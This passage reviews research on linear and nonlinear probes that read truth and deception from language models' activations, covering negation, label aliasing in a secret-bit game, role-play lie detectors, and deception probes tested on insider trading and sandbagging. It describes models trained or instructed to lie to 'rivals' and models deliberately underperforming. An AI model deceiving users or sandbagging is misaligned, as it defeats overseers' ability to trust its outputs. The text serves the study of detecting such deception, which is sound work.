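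The sizes of the two directions fit this pattern. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. If we use these shares as the squared lengths in the formula, the score on negated statements should be reversed at layer 7 and uninformative at layer 12. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues suggest that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth.

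They also conclude that the model has not yet computed truth in the early layers. The small share of t_G supports this, but the reversed scores alone do not. The product τp records whether the statement would be true without "not". If an early layer contained only this product and the polarity, truth would be stored as an XOR, and no linear probe could read it from affirmative and negated statements together. If the layer also contained a weak t_G, a linear probe trained on both could succeed. A probe trained and tested only on negated statements can't show whether t_G is present, because it can succeed by reading τp and reversing the sign.

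### Whether the fault lies in the probe or the model

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failure to generalize across negation to the language model. They trained three linear probes and an MLP on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the corresponding negated statements, counting an AUC above 0.5 as success.

| Model | Topics with successful generalisation |
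|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

On Llama-2-7B, the linear probes and the MLP failed on every topic. From the 13B chat model upwards, the four probes performed almost identically. The probes were trained on the same statements for every model, so the differences between models must come largely from their representations. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that simple probes can find a consistent representation when there is one.

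Other evidence supports this reading. True and false statements were poorly separated in Llama-2-7B on most topics, even before any test of generalisation. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes generalised better on larger models, including when the training data contained negations.

The evidence that the probe's training data are at fault is just as direct, because adding negated statements improved generalisation in the same models. Under the formula, both explanations can be right. The model determines the lengths of t_G and t_P, while the training data determine whether the probe can distinguish them. Affirmative statements are enough if t_G is longer, but if t_P is longer, the probe will fail on negated statements unless its training data include some.

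For the same reason, the zeros for Llama-2-7B do not show that its representations lack information about truth. An AUC of 0.1 and an AUC of 0.5 both count as failures, but an AUC of 0.1 means that the probe has found a feature strongly related to truth but has the wrong sign for negated statements. Bao and colleagues also probed only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B, that layer was close to the one where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong.

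The data explanation fits least easily with the last column of Levinstein and Herrmann's results, where adding negated company statements to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60%. But these 550 statements made up only about 3% of that data. In the example with lengths 1 and 2, adding so few negations would move the difference-of-means score for a true negated statement only from −3 to about −2.7. An MLP can learn more from rare examples than a difference-of-means probe can, so the imbalance may not fully explain the result. Levinstein and Herrmann also probed three late layers at the final word, whereas Marks and Tegmark used earlier layers and the full stop.

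Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested the representation more directly by training and testing each probe on the same kind of altered statement. They altered statements by adding typos, negating them, changing the word order, or translating them into French or Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the altered statements were using perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens.

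Linear and nonlinear probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both started with an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple true and false statements. Both became less accurate as perplexity rose, with similar standardised slopes of −0.43 and −0.46. Performance also fell on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to its training data.

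These probes were trained on the altered statements, so a rule that worked only for the original wording cannot explain the decline. The result is therefore better evidence about the representation than a failure to generalise across negation. However, it covers only the final token, and the CLIP study showed how much information can remain elsewhere. Automatic edits can also change what a statement means, which would lower any probe's score. Even with a lower AUC, the probes could still separate many of the altered statements.

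### When truth and another label always agree

When a truth probe fails on natural text, it is hard to tell what it learned instead. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the alternative is known exactly. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to give allies the true bit and rivals the opposite one.

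With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, because a probe trained only on these conversations receives the same labels whether the experimenter calls it a truth probe or an answer probe. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so the same scores must satisfy

AUC for truth + AUC for prescribed answer = 1.

One version of Gemma-2-9B learned through reinforcement learning to give false answers to rivals, and did so in every test conversation. A linear probe trained on conversations with allies had a mean AUC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. A linear probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was still perfectly readable from those activations, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the model had hidden or discarded it.

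The bit is the XOR of the prescribed answer and the user's role, so the second probe, which is linear, could not have computed it from those two alone. The representation must therefore have contained something more, possibly just a copy of the bit from the prompt. Retraining also roughly doubled the number of examples, so the improvement does not isolate the effect of separating the labels. Aliasing does not always cause a reversal. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained on conversations with allies still reached AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

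A further experiment shows that when one linear probe fails, another may still succeed. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using 14 differently worded prompts, and trained a new probe on the ally conversations for each prompt. These probes' AUCs on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on ally conversations under a reference prompt and used without retraining, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 prompts. For one prompt, both probes classified new ally conversations perfectly, but their AUCs on the same rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986. The failed probe had missed information that another linear probe could detect, though neither was trained on any rival conversations.

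Lie detectors have similar problems with labels that are less closely aligned. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on three language models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They defined a lie by comparison with what the model says as an ordinary assistant. All eight probes were linear and differed mainly in their training data.

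The character prompts introduced another shortcut, because every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed an ordinary one. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. Many of the probes failed, especially in this version.

To find out why, they built three datasets in which truth conflicted with another property:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples rewarded false answers, which made the next false answer more likely than the true one.
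- **A character's belief:** the prompt said that a character privately believed something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say it.
- **Compliance:** the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it.

Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three and separated true from false answers best overall. The other probes' failures therefore did not show that role-play had erased the distinction or made it nonlinear. The new probe's success on the compliance test is the least surprising of the three, since its training data included conflicts with instructions. The probe may still rely on some property that nobody has tested.

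### Keeping only the directions that transfer

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restricted the directions that the probe could use, rather than changing its training examples as von Klinski and colleagues did. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recognise deception in role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. Two tests concerned insider trading, and the third concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

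Yoo and Skapars first found the 100 principal components of the training activations, the directions in which those activations vary most. They then added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved the AUC on the new kind of deception. The probe's weights always came from the role-playing data. The search used labelled examples from the new data, but they measured the final AUC on examples the search had not used.

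| Test | Ordinary probe | Selected components | Probe trained on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

The search selected an average of 15 components for the first test and 14 for the second. In the other insider-trading test, it selected 8, but the ordinary probe already had an AUC of 0.874, which left less room for improvement.

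The ordinary probe had access to all of these directions, and the role-playing data contained enough information to set their weights. It failed because training gave too much weight to other directions. Restricting a linear probe cannot add information to the representation or make the probe more expressive, so neither can explain the gain. Likewise, if an MLP fails and a restricted linear probe succeeds, a linear rule can still extract the information from the representation.

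Finding the right components without labels from the new data is much harder. Choosing the same number of components by largest variance worked far less well on the two tests in the table. Yoo and Skapars also asked a language model to describe each component from the examples at its two extremes and to rate how well it would generalise. Keeping the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUC to 0.881 on the insider trading report, but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. The study covers one layer of one model and one source of training data, so we don't know whether other deception probes fail for the same reason.

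### Four-class labels and nonlinear probes

All the improvements so far came from linear probes. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which MLPs generalised better than linear probes when detecting whether a language model's own answer to a trivia question was correct.

With ordinary labels, a probe can use surface cues such as answer length. Bhandari and colleagues prevented this by appending "True" or "False" to each answer and having the probe predict whether the appended word matched the answer's correctness. They balanced the four combinations of correct or wrong answer and "True" or "False", so neither the answer's style nor the appended word predicted the label by itself.

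The probes were trained on TriviaQA questions and tested on two other question sets without retraining. The table compares AUCs for a four-class MLP, a four-class linear discriminant, and an MLP trained with ordinary labels.

| Model and test set | Four-class MLP | Four-class linear | Ordinary MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2b, PopQA | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
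| Llama-3.2-3B, HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The four-class MLP beat the ordinary MLP in five of the six comparisons, but on new TriviaQA questions the ordinary MLP was more accurate for Gemma and Llama. We would expect this reversal if ordinary labels let a probe use cues that stop working on other datasets.

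However, the ordinary probe read the end of the answer, while the four-class probe read the appended word. The model may have processed the answer's correctness further once it could compare the answer with "True" or "False", and the ordinary probe could not have found information that arose only then. When Bhandari and colleagues applied the four-class probes to the end of the answer, the probes still worked for Gemma but performed near chance for Llama and showed no significant signal for Qwen. The comparison therefore does not show how much information the ordinary probes missed at the end of the answer.

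Bhandari and colleagues also conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the signal for correctness, but their labels put linear probes at a disadvantage. The probes must predict whether the appended word matches the answer's correctness, which is an XOR-type question, like shape in the earlier XOR code. If the representation simply added one vector for correctness and another for the appended word, no linear probe could answer this question, even though correctness itself would be encoded linearly. An MLP could answer it by computing the comparison from the two vectors. The linear probes did better than chance, so some of the comparison was linearly readable from the models' representations, but the MLP's advantage may reflect the task more than how these models encode correctness. Training a separate linear probe for each appended word would remove the disadvantage but bring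 back the surface cues.

They also retrained the MLP for Gemma on only the directions with the largest variation in the training data. With 256 directions, it kept all of its above-chance performance on PopQA. With 32 it kept about a quarter, and with 16 the result was no longer significant. Yoo and Skapars found that 8 to 15 components were enough for deception, but they chose components by how well they transferred, not by variance. In both studies, choosing by variance worked badly on the hardest new data.

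The exception in the table, Qwen on PopQA, shows the pattern that the linear control was designed to detect. The MLP was much better than the linear probes on new TriviaQA questions, but all three linear methods beat it on PopQA, where a difference-of-means probe did best with an AUC of 0.67. The MLP may have learned a nonlinear rule that worked only on TriviaQA. The labels could also explain the result, because the models often responded to PopQA's obscure questions by asking for clarification, and the automatic scoring counted those responses as wrong.
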